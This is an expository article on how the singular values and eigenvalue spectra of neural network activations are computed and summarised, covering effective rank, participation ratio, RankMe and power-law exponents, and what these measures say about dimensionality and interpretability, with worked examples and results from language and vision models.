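# What the singular values of neural activations show about dimensionality and interpretability

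## Activation matrices, singular values and the Gram matrix

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer uses as input. The list for one input is a point in a space with one dimension per number, so the lists for many inputs form a cloud of points. The singular values of the activations measure how far this cloud extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. In some layers a handful of directions account for nearly all of the cloud's extent, while in others it is spread across hundreds.

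Some researchers take activations that spread across many directions as a sign of a rich representation. Others take activations concentrated in a few directions as a sign that the layer is orderly and may be interpretable. A third group doubts that the distribution of activations has any bearing on interpretability. The dispute is partly about evidence, but much of it depends on which matrix each researcher decomposed and how.

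### From a network to a matrix

Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the vector at any depth as a running sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. This sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The layers contain far more neurons than that. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons up to that point outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to one.

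An activation matrix X has n rows and d columns, where each row holds the d activations that one input produces at a chosen place in the network. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, takes a typical approach and builds X from the residual-stream vectors that a model produces over a large body of text.

Studies differ in what they use as a row. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses two versions. In one, the rows are the tokens of a single prompt, so the matrix describes how varied the vectors are within one text. In the other, each row is the average vector of a whole prompt, so the matrix describes how far apart different texts lie. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses only the last token of each text, because its vector draws on the whole context and directly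 determines the prediction of the next token. The choice of rows can reverse the result. If a layer gave all the tokens of a text nearly the same vector, but gave every text a different one, the token-by-token matrix would look concentrated and the text-by-text matrix would look spread out.

### The singular value decomposition

A toy layer with two coordinates and four inputs illustrates the algebra. Let the rows of X be (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

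The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a product:

X = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V, v₁, v₂, ..., are perpendicular unit vectors in the layer's d-dimensional space. The columns of U are also perpendicular unit vectors, but with one entry per input. Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values in descending order, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ... ≥ 0. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank of X, which is at most the smaller of n and d. A prompt of 50 tokens therefore yields at most 50 non-zero singular values, even in a layer with thousands of coordinates.

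The cloud of activations is longest along v₁, the unit vector v that maximizes ‖Xv‖², the sum of the squared projections of the rows of X onto v. The maximum is σ₁². Each later vector maximizes the same sum among unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Multiplying both sides of the decomposition on the right by V gives XV = UΣ, so the coordinate of input j along vᵢ is σᵢ times the j-th entry of uᵢ.

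In the toy layer, the cloud is longest along the first coordinate, so v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). The projections onto v₁ are 3, −3, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 18, so σ₁ = √18 ≈ 4.24. The projections onto v₂ are 0, 0, 1 and −1, which gives σ₂ = √2 ≈ 1.41. Dividing the projections by the singular values gives u₁ ≈ (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) and u₂ ≈ (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71). Only the first two inputs contribute to the first direction, and only the last two contribute to the second.

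Here the singular directions coincide with the coordinate axes, but in a real layer they generally do not. Rotating the cloud replaces X with XQ, where Q is a rotation matrix, and XQ = UΣ(QᵀV)ᵀ. The directions in V rotate with the cloud, but the singular values don't change. This is convenient for the residual stream because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, one could rotate the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior.

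Singular directions are less dependable than singular values. Flipping the signs of vᵢ and uᵢ together gives an equally valid decomposition, so the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. Equal singular values create a larger ambiguity. If the last two rows of the example were (0, 3) and (0, −3), both singular values would be 4.24, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane could serve as v₁ and v₂. Nearly equal values have a similar effect, because a little noise mixes their directions. Interpreting a single singular direction therefore requires a gap between its singular value and the neighbouring ones.

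### Two Gram matrices with the same eigenvalues

A Gram matrix is a table of inner products, and the activation matrix X has two. XᵀX is d × d and contains the inner products of the columns, which correspond to the layer's coordinates. XXᵀ is n × n and contains the inner products of the rows, which correspond to inputs. Its entry (i, j) is large when inputs i and j have long activation vectors that point in similar directions.

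Substituting the SVD into the first gives

XᵀX = (UΣVᵀ)ᵀ(UΣVᵀ) = VΣUᵀUΣVᵀ = VΣ²Vᵀ

The middle step works because the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, so UᵀU is the identity. (Here U, Σ and V keep only the columns that belong to non-zero singular values.) By the same route,

XXᵀ = UΣVᵀVΣUᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ

Each right-hand side is an eigendecomposition. An eigenvector of a matrix is a non-zero vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The columns of V are therefore eigenvectors of XᵀX, the columns of U are eigenvectors of XXᵀ, and the non-zero eigenvalues of both matrices are the squares of the non-zero singular values of X.

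In the example XᵀX = diag(18, 2), the 2 × 2 matrix with 18 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The other Gram matrix is

```
 9  −9   0   0
−9   9   0   0
 0   0   1  −1
 0   0  −1   1
```

with eigenvalues 18, 2, 0 and 0. The two zeros appear because four inputs in a two-dimensional layer can fill only two dimensions.

Either XXᵀ or XᵀX can be used, and the smaller one takes less computation. Skean and colleagues defined their measures on XXᵀ and Li and colleagues on a rescaled XᵀX, so for the same X the non-zero eigenvalues would differ only by a constant factor. Notation is more likely to cause confusion. Li and colleagues write σᵢ for eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, although σᵢ usually stands for singular values, and some authors store inputs as columns, which swaps the roles of the two Gram matrices.

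Squaring exaggerates the relative differences between values, so it matters whether a paper plots singular values or eigenvalues. In the example, the singular values, 4.24 and 1.41, have a ratio of 3 to 1, and the larger makes up 75% of their sum. The eigenvalues, 18 and 2, have a ratio of 9 to 1, and the larger makes up 90% of their sum. Unless all the non-zero values are equal, the eigenvalues look more concentrated than the singular values.

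Squared singular values also measure the error from discarding directions. The SVD expresses X as a sum of rank-one matrices, X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + .... Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936 that the first k terms give the best approximation to X by any matrix of rank k or less, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared errors over all the entries. That error equals the sum of the squared singular values left out. In the example, keeping one term turns the rows into (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0). The error is 2, while the squared entries of the original matrix sum to 20. One direction therefore captures 90% of the matrix by this measure, though it erases every difference between the third and fourth inputs.

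### What the mean adds

The rows of the example average to zero, but the rows of real activation matrices rarely do. Centring means subtracting the average row μ from every row. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) expresses this as multiplication by the matrix H = I − **11**ᵀ/n, where **1** is a column of n ones. Centring moves the cloud of points to the origin without changing its shape, which *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes as removing the effect of translations.

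If X is centred, its sample covariance matrix is the Gram matrix divided by n − 1, or XᵀX/(n − 1). The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are therefore σᵢ²/(n − 1), and each is the variance of the activations along one principal direction, which is a right singular vector of the centred data. In the example these variances are 18/3 = 6 and 2/3 ≈ 0.67. Some authors divide by n instead, which rescales all the eigenvalues by the same factor and doesn't change their shares of the total.

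Without centring, the eigenvalues mix variance with the position of the cloud. Write X as its centred version X_c plus the mean repeated in every row, X = X_c + **1**μᵀ. Multiplying out gives

XᵀX = X_cᵀX_c + nμμᵀ

The cross terms vanish because the columns of X_c sum to zero. This leaves the centred Gram matrix plus a rank-one term, which points along the mean and grows with the square of the mean's length.

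Adding (10, 0) to every row of the example gives (13, 0), (7, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1). The distances between the points don't change, but XᵀX becomes diag(418, 2) because the mean adds 4 × 10² = 400 to the first entry. If the mean is (0, 10) instead, the coordinate with the least variance comes first in the spectrum.

| Mean added to each row | XᵀX | Singular values | Largest eigenvalue's share |
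|---|---|---|---|
| none | diag(18, 2) | 4.24, 1.41 | 90% |
| (10, 0) | diag(418, 2) | 20.45, 1.41 | 99.5% |
| (0, 10) | diag(18, 402) | 20.05, 4.24 | 95.7% |

Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, analysed how centring changes the eigenvalues in general. Centring lowers their sum by exactly n‖μ‖², which is 400 in both shifted examples. The two spectra also interlace, meaning that the j-th centred eigenvalue is at most the j-th uncentred one and at least the (j+1)-th. The mean can therefore greatly inflate the largest eigenvalue, but every other uncentred eigenvalue stays between two neighbouring centred ones. How much this matters in real networks is an empirical question, and some standard measures skip centring.

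### Activations and weights

The SVD applies to any matrix, and interpretability researchers use it on a network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, as well as on its activations. Feucht warns readers not to assume that the two uses are related. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposes the weight matrix that converts a model's final vector into a score for each word in the vocabulary. This requires no input text, whereas computing an activation matrix requires choosing inputs first.

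When a layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W, the singular values of the output XW depend on X as well as W. If the rows of X are all multiples of one vector, XW has at most one non-zero singular value, even if W scales every direction equally. Something similar happens in attention heads, which move information between tokens. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) compared each head's query–key weights with a matrix that the head generates from text. In the three models with 128-dimensional heads, it took 10 or 11 singular components to reach a fixed share of the variance in the generated matrix, compared with 66 to 75 for the weights.

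The spectra of weights and activations can also change separately. *GRRR* (2026) compared weights before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In one aggressive case the weights changed a lot, but the old and new lists of singular values had an average cosine similarity of 0.99993, which corresponds to a difference of about 1% in their shape. Li and colleagues, working with other models, found that post-training changes the spectrum of activations, with some methods spreading it and others concentrating it.

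Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, tracked the weight and activation spectra through the same training runs of a small language model, taking activations from the final token of each of 15,000 texts. The attention weight spectrum became more concentrated early in training and then levelled off, while the activation spectrum first spread out and became concentrated only later. Each training condition had one full run, so the timing may not be typical, but in these runs the weight spectrum was clearly not a substitute for the activation spectrum. The evidence in the following sections concerns activations unless stated otherwise.

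### Features and what it means to interpret them

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the gender of a noun. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three definitions and tentatively chose properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. It also assumed that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later relaxed the first assumption to allow a feature to occupy several dimensions, as the days of the week might, provided that features still add and scale.

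Interpretability is the degree to which a person can state what some part of a representation stands for and correctly predict when it will be active. A neuron is interpretable if the inputs that activate it share a recognisable property, though many neurons respond to unrelated mixtures. This standard suits layers where something such as an activation function singles out the coordinate axes, which is not the case in the residual stream. A principal direction is interpretable if someone can name the difference between the inputs at its two ends. Researchers can also train a separate model to find directions that are each active on few inputs. These learned sparse features are interpretable if each has a clear meaning. A layer might do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so anyone who claims that spectra predict interpretability has to specify which standard they mean.

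Superposition is the main reason the standards give different results. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features with overlapping directions can interfere with each other, but they seldom do when they are rarely active. An SVD of those activations would return two perpendicular directions, so at least three of the five features would have no direction of their own.

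The usual tool for recovering such features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes how to sample activations from a language model, train the autoencoder on them, and score how well automated descriptions fit the learned features. Anthropic described a dictionary with 13 million features and guessed that the model contained at least a hundred times more, since the model had information about small coffee shops in San Francisco for which the dictionary had no entry.

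Researchers often call the learned directions "latents" because, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes, the word "feature" covers several ideas. It is still uncertain whether these are the directions the network itself uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of fifty open questions in this area, counted two as answered. It concluded that researchers can run dictionary learning at large scale, but that recovering a network's true features remains unresolved.

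## Ways to reduce a spectrum to one number

A layer with 1,000 coordinates has up to 1,000 singular values, so a study that follows 30 layers through 100 training checkpoints has up to three million to compare. Most researchers reduce each spectrum to a single number, usually one that can be read as a count of dimensions.

The simplest measure is the rank, which counts the nonzero singular values, but it is of little use on real activations. Noise and rounding error leave almost every singular value slightly above zero, so the rank of a large sample usually equals the width of the layer. The usual alternatives give less weight to directions with less variance. They differ in how sharply they reduce the weight of weaker directions, and they can disagree by a factor of a hundred on the same layer.

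### The participation ratio

Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ ... be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and let pᵢ = λᵢ/Σⱼλⱼ be the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction. The shares add up to 1, like probabilities. The toy layer from the previous section has squared singular values of 18 and 2, so its shares are 0.9 and 0.1.

The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = 1 / Σpᵢ²

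If n directions share the variance equally, each share is 1/n and the participation ratio is n. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) points out that shrinking one of those n equal eigenvalues gives a value between n − 1 and n, which makes the ratio a soft version of the rank. In the toy layer, the participation ratio is 1/(0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 1.22. Small samples bias the ratio, as a later section explains.

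The formula comes from physics. *Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026) traces it to work by Bell and Dean in 1970, and physicists still use it to measure localisation, for example whether a wave in a disordered material spreads out or stays in one place. *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky, 2009) applied it to simulated neurons as an "effective number of principal components". It also takes little computation, because it can be calculated without finding the eigenvalues. As *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes, it equals the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries, divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries.

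### Effective rank, stable rank and the family they form

The covariance effective rank starts from the Shannon entropy of the shares, −Σpᵢ log pᵢ. The entropy is zero when one direction holds all the variance, and log n when n directions share it equally. Taking the exponential turns it into a count:

covariance effective rank = exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ)

For the toy layer the entropy is 0.325 and the effective rank is 1.38.

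The name comes from *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007). Some signal-processing problems involve searching for parameters that make a matrix lose rank. Gradient descent can't minimize an integer, so Roy and Vetterli wanted a smooth substitute. Their definition applies to any matrix and uses its singular values, divided by their sum, as the shares. They proved that the result lies between 1 and the rank, and that rotating or rescaling the matrix doesn't change it. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, so applying their definition to the covariance matrix gives the formula above.

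Roy and Vetterli also used a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell to give the effective rank a concrete meaning. If R independent random vectors each have M uncorrelated coordinates, there are M^R possible products of one coordinate from each vector. When R is large, a much smaller number K of these products accounts for nearly all the variance. The R-th root of K approaches the exponential of the entropy, so the effective rank is the average number of coordinates per vector that matter.

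The stable rank compares the whole spectrum with its largest value:

stable rank = Σσᵢ² / σ₁² = 1 / p₁

The second equality holds when X is centred. *Representations Have Trajectories* (Gowda and Mittal, 2026) credits this measure to Rudelson and Vershynin (2007). Its value for the toy layer is 20/18 ≈ 1.11.

All three statistics belong to one family. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, derives them from the Rényi entropy, a generalisation of Shannon's with an adjustable order q. The corresponding count is

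R_q = (Σpᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Setting q = 2 gives the participation ratio. As q approaches 1, the formula approaches the covariance effective rank, and as q goes to infinity, it approaches 1/p₁. A larger q puts more weight on the largest eigenvalue. Ecologists have long used the same formula to count the effective number of species in a community, where a few common species may account for most of the animals.

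The family is easier to picture as a set of averages. Average the shares pᵢ, weighting each direction by its own share, and take the reciprocal. The geometric mean gives the covariance effective rank, the arithmetic mean gives the participation ratio, and using the maximum in place of a mean gives the stable rank. A geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, which never exceeds the maximum, so for every spectrum

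stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ covariance effective rank ≤ rank

All four agree only when the non-zero eigenvalues are equal.

These measures can differ widely on the same spectrum. Suppose one direction holds half the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The stable rank is 2, the participation ratio is 4.0 and the covariance effective rank is 63. Splitting that second half among more directions would raise the effective rank without limit, but the participation ratio would stay below 4, because the dominant direction alone contributes 0.25 to the sum of squared shares.

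Del Giudice recommends the entropy version for general use and the participation ratio as a cautious estimate, but almost never recommends 1/p₁, because it ignores every eigenvalue after the first. This advice doesn't fully apply to neural networks, where researchers sometimes want to detect a single dominant direction. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), which concerns weight matrices, uses the stable rank because it takes the least computation of the three to control and depends directly on σ₁.

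Gowda and Mittal used the stable rank and an entropy-based rank computed from singular values. They trained 4,084 small networks and looked for runs in which the activations collapsed onto a single direction. In 1,106 runs, both measures stayed near their minimum. In another 1,045, the stable rank fell and did not recover, but the entropy-based rank ended above 1.5, so the activations still varied somewhat outside the top direction. The stable rank alone would not have separated these two groups.

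### RankMe

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, wanted a way to choose between image models trained without labels. Their statistic applies the entropy formula to the singular values of the activation matrix, not to their squares:

RankMe = exp(−Σsᵢ log sᵢ), where sᵢ = σᵢ/Σⱼσⱼ + ε

The constant ε, typically 10⁻⁷, keeps the logarithm finite. Apart from ε, the measure is Roy and Vetterli's effective rank of X itself. Garrido and colleagues advise using it only to compare different runs of one training method, because performance also depends on other things.

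Squaring exaggerates the differences between values, so using σ instead of λ gives the tail much more weight. The count rises from 1.38 to 1.75 in the toy layer, and from 63 to 928 in the example with one dominant direction and 1,000 weak ones.

Whether the entropy is computed from λᵢ or σᵢ also affects what the number means. Campbell's result concerns random vectors whose variances are the values used in the entropy. The variances of activations are proportional to λᵢ, so their "average number of coordinates that matter" is the covariance effective rank. RankMe gives the corresponding number for hypothetical activations whose variances are proportional to σᵢ. It may still be a useful predictor, but it doesn't count the dimensions of the actual activations in the same sense.

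The original RankMe also skips centring. Adding (10, 0) to every row of the toy matrix lowers RankMe from 1.75 to 1.27, although the cloud keeps its shape. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) found that skipping centring can change the direction of a trend. In three runs that fine-tuned a small language model with too high a learning rate, a centred version of RankMe fell every time, while the original rose in two of the three.

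### Variance thresholds and power laws

The 95% energy rank is the smallest k for which p₁ + ... + p_k is at least 0.95, where "energy" is a signal-processing term for a sum of squares. By the Eckart–Young result in the previous section, it is the smallest number of directions needed to reconstruct the centred activations with a squared error of at most 5% of their total energy. This statistic is the easiest to explain, but its cut-off is arbitrary. The toy layer needs two directions to reach 95% but only one to reach 90%. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) uses the participation ratio to avoid choosing a threshold.

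A variance threshold and the participation ratio can give very different dimensionalities for the same network. In a simulation of 1,000 randomly connected neurons by Abbott and colleagues, 10% of the principal directions, or about 100, accounted for 90% of the variance. The participation ratio grew with the strength of the connections, but even in a much more strongly connected network it was only about 2% of the number of neurons. The threshold therefore gave at least five times as many dimensions as the participation ratio in the first network.

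The power-law exponent α describes how quickly the eigenvalues fall. If λᵢ is roughly proportional to i^(−α), then log λᵢ ≈ c − α log i for some constant c, so a plot of log λᵢ against log i is close to a straight line with slope −α. Researchers fit this line and report α. A larger α means a more concentrated spectrum. A later section covers what α implies about how smoothly activations vary with the input.

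Unlike the other statistics, which are counts, α is a rate. Li and colleagues, who use it alongside an entropy-based rank, note that it doesn't depend on the width of the layer. If a layer with α = 1 is widened from 1,000 dimensions to 10,000, the participation ratio rises from 34 to 58 and the 95% energy rank from 688 to about 6,130, while α stays at 1. However, α describes a spectrum well only if the spectrum follows a power law. Garrido and colleagues object that this assumption fails when a representation has collapsed onto a few directions, which is one of the cases researchers most want to detect.

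### Why "the dimensionality" has no single value

The table below applies the counts to the toy layer and to a spectrum with 1,000 dimensions and λᵢ = 1/i. Both are centred.

| Statistic | Formula | Eigenvalues 18 and 2 | λᵢ = 1/i, 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1/p₁ | 1.11 | 7.5 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σpᵢ² | 1.22 | 34 |
| Covariance effective rank | exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ) | 1.38 | 180 |
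| 95% energy rank | smallest k with p₁ + ... + p_k ≥ 0.95 | 2 | 688 |
| Singular-value effective rank (RankMe without ε) | exp(−Σsᵢ log sᵢ) | 1.75 | 787 |
| Rank | number of non-zero λᵢ | 2 | 1,000 |

Some entries in the last column are easy to check by hand. The eigenvalues 1/i for i up to 1,000 sum to 7.485 and the largest is 1, so the stable rank is 7.485. Their squares sum to 1.644, so the participation ratio is 7.485²/1.644, or about 34. The energy rank is 688 because 95% of 7.485 is 7.111, and the running total first reaches that at the 688th term.

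Real layers can look much like this. Wang measured the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 1,024 coordinates per layer. The top direction held 13.4% of the variance, so 1/p₁ was about 7.5. The covariance effective rank was 193 and RankMe was 771. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 95% energy rank was about 690. Depending on the statistic, one could reasonably describe this layer as having seven dimensions or nearly eight hundred, and massive activations can widen the gap.

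The right statistic depends on the question. The stable rank measures how far one direction dominates, and the energy rank measures how many directions a compressed copy would need. A claim that a layer is "low-dimensional" is incomplete without the statistic used.

The choice of measure affects trends as well as levels. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) trained small language models with feed-forward layers of different widths. With AdamW, a standard algorithm for updating a network's weights, the covariance effective rank grew roughly as the width to the power 0.66 and the participation ratio as the width to the power 0.29. An eightfold increase in width therefore multiplies the effective rank by about 3.9 but the participation ratio by only 1.8. Most of the added dimensions had little variance. With a newer algorithm called Muon, the two exponents were much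 closer, at 0.96 and 0.82, so Muon's advantage over AdamW looks much larger when measured by the participation ratio.

Some researchers report several statistics together. Jha and Reagen (2026) argue that any single number leaves out some information about the spectrum, so in *NerVE* they combine the entropy and the participation ratio with a measure of how far the running total of variance lies above that of a flat spectrum.

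All of these statistics also ignore the size of the cloud. Doubling every activation quadruples the total variance but doesn't change each direction's share of it. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected metaphors about twelve topics from 15 language models and converted each response to a vector. "Time" was the third least diverse topic by total variance, but among the two most diverse by effective rank and participation ratio. Most responses compared time to a river, and the small scatter around that cluster pointed in many directions. A spectrum can therefore be spread out even when all the inputs produce nearly the same vector.

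### One name for several quantities

Papers also use the name RankMe for two different statistics. Li and colleagues compute theirs from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which makes it the covariance effective rank. On the layer that Wang measured, the two statistics differ by a factor of four. Li and colleagues use the same formula throughout, so their comparisons between checkpoints still hold, but their values aren't comparable with those of Garrido and colleagues, and trends in one statistic may not appear in the other.

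"Effective rank" is just as ambiguous. Wang uses it for the entropy of eigenvalues, Gowda and Mittal for the entropy of singular values, and Balduzzi for the participation ratio.

*TGO-I* (Kapil and Upla, 2026), a study of an image transformer, computes the "stable rank" of the covariance matrix instead of the activation matrix X. This squares the singular values a second time and pulls the result towards 1. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) defines its participation ratio on singular values without squaring them. Its matrix is a cross-covariance between two learned representations, so the choice is reasonable, but the same formula applied to X gives a far larger number than the usual formula does.

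| Name | Where | What the formula uses | Eigenvalues 18 and 2 | λᵢ = 1/i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Garrido and colleagues | entropy of σᵢ | 1.75 | 787 |
| RankMe | Li and colleagues | entropy of λᵢ | 1.38 | 180 |
| Effective rank | Balduzzi | (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² | 1.22 | 34 |
| Stable rank | Gowda and Mittal | Σλᵢ/λ₁ | 1.11 | 7.5 |
| Stable rank | Kapil and Upla | Σλᵢ²/λ₁² | 1.01 | 1.6 |
| Participation ratio | *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* | (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ² | 1.60 | 510 |

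In the table, both spectra are those of a centred activation matrix, with λᵢ = σᵢ² up to a constant factor. Interpreting a paper's formula reliably requires checking whether it uses singular values or eigenvalues, which matrix they come from, and whether the authors centred the data.

### Linear and intrinsic dimension

Every statistic in this section describes linear dimension, which is how the cloud of activations fills a set of perpendicular directions. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the curve or surface where the activations lie. Either can be larger than the other.

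Activations spread evenly around a circle, at the points (cos θ, sin θ), have an intrinsic dimension of 1 because the single number θ identifies each point. But cos θ and sin θ each have a variance of 1/2 and are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix has two equal eigenvalues and every count in the first table gives 2. When Abbott and colleagues drove their simulated network with a strong rhythmic input, its activity settled into a roughly circular orbit that filled two principal directions.

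A curve is one-dimensional but can extend along many directions. A helix, for example, extends along three. Adding the coordinates cos 2θ and sin 2θ to a circle gives a closed curve with four equal eigenvalues, and each further pair, such as cos 3θ and sin 3θ, adds two more. A network's activations could therefore have a spectrum spread over many eigenvalues while representing only one quantity.

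The opposite happens when a cloud is solid but elongated. Del Giudice's example is a long, thin ellipsoid in three dimensions. Its intrinsic dimension is 3, because the points inside it vary in all three directions, but its entropy-based effective dimension is only 1.5.

Estimating intrinsic dimension requires information about which points are close together, which the spectrum of the whole cloud doesn't contain. One method uses the distances between nearest neighbours. Another computes the participation ratio separately in small neighbourhoods, since a short arc of a circle is almost a straight line. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) compared both methods with the global participation ratio and the 95% threshold, on recurrent networks that sorted synthetic texts into two to ten classes. The two global measures came closest to the dimension that theory predicted.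 That result depends on the task's nearly flat geometry. Del Giudice concludes that no method of estimating intrinsic dimension is best for all data.

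## The view that spread marks a richer representation

The case for spread is that a layer whose activations have collapsed onto a few directions has lost distinctions between inputs that a more spread-out layer may keep. Neither a later layer nor a researcher can tell two inputs apart from their activations if the activation vectors are identical. A linear readout, which predicts a quantity from a fixed weighted sum of the activations, can only order a group of inputs along a line if their activations differ only in that direction.

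Garrido and colleagues made the argument precise when they proposed RankMe. Let Y be a target matrix with one row per input and one column per class. A linear readout approximates Y by XW + **1**bᵀ, where X holds the activations, W the weights, and b one constant per class. Multiplying X by W can't raise its rank, and adding the constants raises it by at most one. If X has rank r, the predictions therefore have rank at most r + 1, and by the Eckart–Young theorem the squared error is at least the sum of the squared singular values of Y after the first r + 1. With 1,000 equally common classes, each marked by a 1 in its own column, the singular values of Y are all equal, so activations of rank 99 would leave at least 90% of Y's sum of squares unexplained. Raising the rank beyond the number of classes doesn't lower this bound any further.

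This bound applies to squared error. High accuracy is easier to achieve, because a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score. One could place 1,000 classes around a circle in a two-dimensional layer, give each class a weight vector pointing at its position, and classify every one correctly. The margins would be tiny, though, so a little noise would cause errors.

There is a larger gap between rank and the statistics that researchers compute. Nearly all real layers have full rank, and a readout with unlimited weights can amplify a weak direction by any amount. In the toy layer from the first section, the third and fourth inputs differ only in the second coordinate, which is 1 for one and −1 for the other. Shrinking that coordinate a hundredfold lowers the covariance effective rank to almost exactly 1, but a readout with a weight 100 times larger still separates the two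 inputs perfectly. The strict argument therefore applies only to directions that have vanished.

The argument applies to weak directions only if something makes them harder to use, such as noise, a penalty on large weights or limited training time. The effect of training time is the easiest to work out. When gradient descent fits a linear readout, each step multiplies the remaining error along the i-th principal direction by about 1 − ηλᵢ, where η is the step size and λᵢ is that direction's eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue limits η. If λᵢ = i^(−α), the hundredth direction takes about 100 times as many steps as the first when α is 1, and 10,000 times as many when α is 2. A concentrated spectrum can therefore make information slow to learn even when the activations still contain it.

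### Two label-free predictors from computer vision

Researchers put this view to practical use in self-supervised vision, where they train image networks without labels. Many methods take two altered versions of an image, such as different crops, and train the network to produce similar vectors for both. A network could do this by giving every image the same vector, so each method includes a way to prevent that. Training can still partly fail when the vectors differ but span only a few directions, which researchers call dimensional collapse. The training loss does not reliably reveal this problem, and researchers cannot check accuracy without labels.

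*α-ReQ* (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) proposed using the power-law exponent α to assess representations without labels. The idea came from recordings of the visual cortex in mice and monkeys, where α is close to 1. The paper's theory favours a middle value, because a large α slows the training of a readout, as described above, and a small α raises an upper bound on the readout's error on new data. This is a moderate form of the view, since it treats spread as good only up to a point.

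They tested it on layers from nine image classifiers of three different designs. Among layers with α above 1, accuracy on an object-recognition dataset called STL10 fell as α rose, with a correlation of −0.92. But deeper layers had exponents closer to 1 and were also more accurate, so depth could explain some of this correlation. A second test avoided the problem by comparing networks trained with one self-supervised method, Barlow Twins, under many different settings. α could still be used to tell good networks from bad ones when the training loss no longer could. Computing α took 3 seconds on the small image dataset CIFAR-10, compared with 48 seconds to train a readout.

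He and Ozay (2022), in *Exploring the Gap Between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning*, changed the spectrum directly by adjusting the outputs of already trained networks so that the eigenvalues decayed at a chosen rate. This improved performance on new tasks and when labels were scarce, across several training methods. The improvement is better evidence than a correlation that the shape of the spectrum itself affects how easily a readout can learn.

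In the larger RankMe study, Garrido and colleagues trained 110 networks of the same design on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using five self-supervised methods that ignore the labels. For each method they varied the learning rate and other settings, including some chosen because they directly affect the rank. They computed RankMe from 25,600 images at the output of the projector, a few extra layers that researchers use during training and then discard. They then trained linear readouts on ImageNet and ten other datasets.

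They chose the setting whose network had the highest RankMe. The table compares the ImageNet accuracy of that choice with the accuracy of choices based on α and on the labels, for five of the nine settings they tested on projector outputs. VICReg, SimCLR and DINO are three of the training methods.

| Setting varied | Chosen with labels | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by α |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, learning rate | 59.7% | 59.7% | 36.2% |
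| SimCLR, temperature | 56.9% | 56.5% | 51.5% |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 56.9% | 56.0% | 56.4% |
| DINO, teacher temperature | 54.6% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| DINO, student temperature | 64.8% | 64.8% | 53.3% |

Choosing by RankMe lost about a third of a percentage point on average over all nine settings. The average loss was also below half a point for readouts placed before the projector, where people normally use these networks. A network's rank on ImageNet also predicted its rank on other image collections almost perfectly.

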